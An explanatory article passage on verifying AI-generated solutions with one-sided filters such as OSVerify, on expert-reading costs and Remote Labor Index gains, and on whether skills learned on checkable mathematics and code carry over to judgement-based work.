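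Adding a second model to check whether each reported error was real fixed most of this, raising the share caught to 94.4% with the 5% allowance and 92.6% without it. A block that looks wrong on its own may be fine in context, so a system that checks blocks separately needs a way to dismiss false alarms.

None of this helps much outside mathematics and software. A researcher could write "this drug slows Parkinson's disease" in formal language, and doing so could expose a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. But the proof would need assumptions about what the drug does in the body, and only experiments can supply those.

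### Saving experts' time

A filter can remove the worst candidates and leave the final verdict to experts. Nie and colleagues call this one-sided verification because rejecting a rare valid solution could lose a discovery, while passing a faulty one only takes some of an expert's time. They therefore cap the share of valid solutions that the filter may reject, usually at 5%, and try to reject as many faulty ones as possible.

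The amount of expert work follows from three shares. If a share $p$ of candidates is valid, and the filter rejects a share $R$ of faulty ones and a share $M$ of valid ones, the experts read on average

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-R)}{p(1-M)}$$

candidates for each valid one they receive. In the example with 10,000 hypotheses, this gives 1 + (0.99 × 0.1)/(0.01 × 0.9) = 12.

The simplest filter has a model judge each candidate many times and rejects those that receive enough negative verdicts. Nie and colleagues found that additional verdicts soon stop improving the filter, because repetition removes only the random variation in the model's verdicts.

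In their system, OSVerify, one model splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A second model decides whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution if it confirms even one serious error. Assessing a specific objection is easier than searching a long proof for anything that might be wrong.

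The researchers tested the system on mathematical problems with known solutions, which they hid from the filter. With gpt-oss-120b and a limit of 5% on valid solutions wrongly rejected, experts would have had 46% fewer faulty solutions to read than with repeated verdicts, averaged over three problem sets. Training the second model raised the reduction to 57%. With gpt-5-mini, the average reduction on the same three sets was only about 35%.

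Putting the gpt-oss-120b results into the formula shows what they would mean if only 1% of solutions were valid:

| Filter | Read per valid solution, competition problems | Read per valid solution, research problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated verdicts | 65 | 68 |
| OSVerify | 32 | 45 |
| OSVerify with training | 12 | 40 |

On research problems, the experts would still read 40 solutions to find a valid one. Results in practice could also be worse, because Nie and colleagues chose each filter's rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested the filter on. A user with a new kind of problem would have to set the threshold in advance.

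More tokens improved filtering here, since OSVerify beat repeated verdicts at every token budget the researchers tried on research problems. The extra tokens helped because OSVerify divided the check into different questions instead of repeating the same one.

Using stronger models, the system also reported mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions held after corrections. In a paper on another long-standing conjecture, the system found a mistake that people had missed and that leading models had not caught in 12 rounds of review. Together with a problem-solving agent, it helped prove three open conjectures without a formal proof checker, and experts confirmed the proofs.

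These results are impressive, but they all come from mathematics, where a single serious error can invalidate an argument and experts usually agree on whether it does. The rule of rejecting anything with one confirmed flaw would be much harder to apply to a business plan or a novel, which can succeed despite many flaws.

### Human-judged work has improved anyway

The Remote Labor Index provides the best evidence that progress can continue where no automatic check exists. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

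More attempts could have produced the same rise if the 2025 agent had had a 2.5% chance on every project. In that case, 21 attempts at each would have given a 41% chance of at least one success. This is the most favourable case, because some projects were surely much harder than others, and coverage then rises more slowly. No program can pick out the successful attempt in freelance work, so a client would also have had to read up to 21 reports or watch up to 21 videos for each project.

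A better model is the more likely explanation. The same Anthropic table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so scores differed by a factor of two among models available within a few months of one another. Part of Fable 5.2's lead may come from longer thinking, because it ran at a high effort setting, which lets a model use more computation on a task. In the most favourable case, three attempts per project with a perfect judge would also have closed the gap between 21% and 41%.

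The distinction between better models and more attempts is not sharp, because some of the improvement in models may have come from training them on the results of repeated sampling.

Some of the rise may also come from parts of the projects that a program can check. A client will reject a video that doesn't play or a spreadsheet with broken formulas, however good the idea behind it. A model that has learned to test its own files will therefore do better with human judges even if its taste hasn't improved, and the total score doesn't separate these two kinds of improvement.

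### Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics and code also improves essays, strategies and research ideas, the lack of automatic checks for that work matters much less. Experiments so far show that some skill carries over, though the gain is usually smaller than on the original task.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models that had extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics didn't improve similarly in other areas. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well to other areas, while imitating written solutions often made the model forget general skills. This suggests that the training method matters as well as the subject. But most of the tests outside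 mathematics also had answers that a program could mark, so the experiment reveals little about taste or judgement.

Nie and colleagues' filter shows that the benefits of training can shrink on problems less like the training data, even within mathematics. They trained its second model mostly on competition problems, using reference solutions to decide which suspected errors were serious. With the 5% limit, training raised the share of faulty solutions caught from 70% to 90% on new competition problems, but only from 58% to 62% on research problems. On Hard2Verify, the share fell from 85% to 83%, because the untrained version already caught nearly all the solutions in which the first model had found a real error.

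Research ideas are further removed from tasks with checkable answers. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models, which tended to produce similar ideas. The number of parameters alone didn't explain the difference. Reasoning models are trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, and the skill of exploring several approaches to a mathematics problem may also help a model think of different hypotheses, which would be a form of transfer.

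However, a wider range of ideas doesn't mean better ideas, and the range still had a gap. Scientists sometimes propose that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Every model did this less often, including agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this tendency from published papers, which mostly report positive findings.

The models' ideas were also rated lowest in the fields where experts disagree most about what counts as a good answer. Social scientists judged them less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in biology, medicine and chemistry did.

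The same study offers the clearest evidence on judgement. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini were strong at mathematics and code for their time, but poor at predicting which ideas scientists would prefer. A model with 14 billion parameters did much better after training on the scientists' own ratings. For this kind of judgement, training on a modest amount of the right human feedback helped more than training on problems that a computer can mark.
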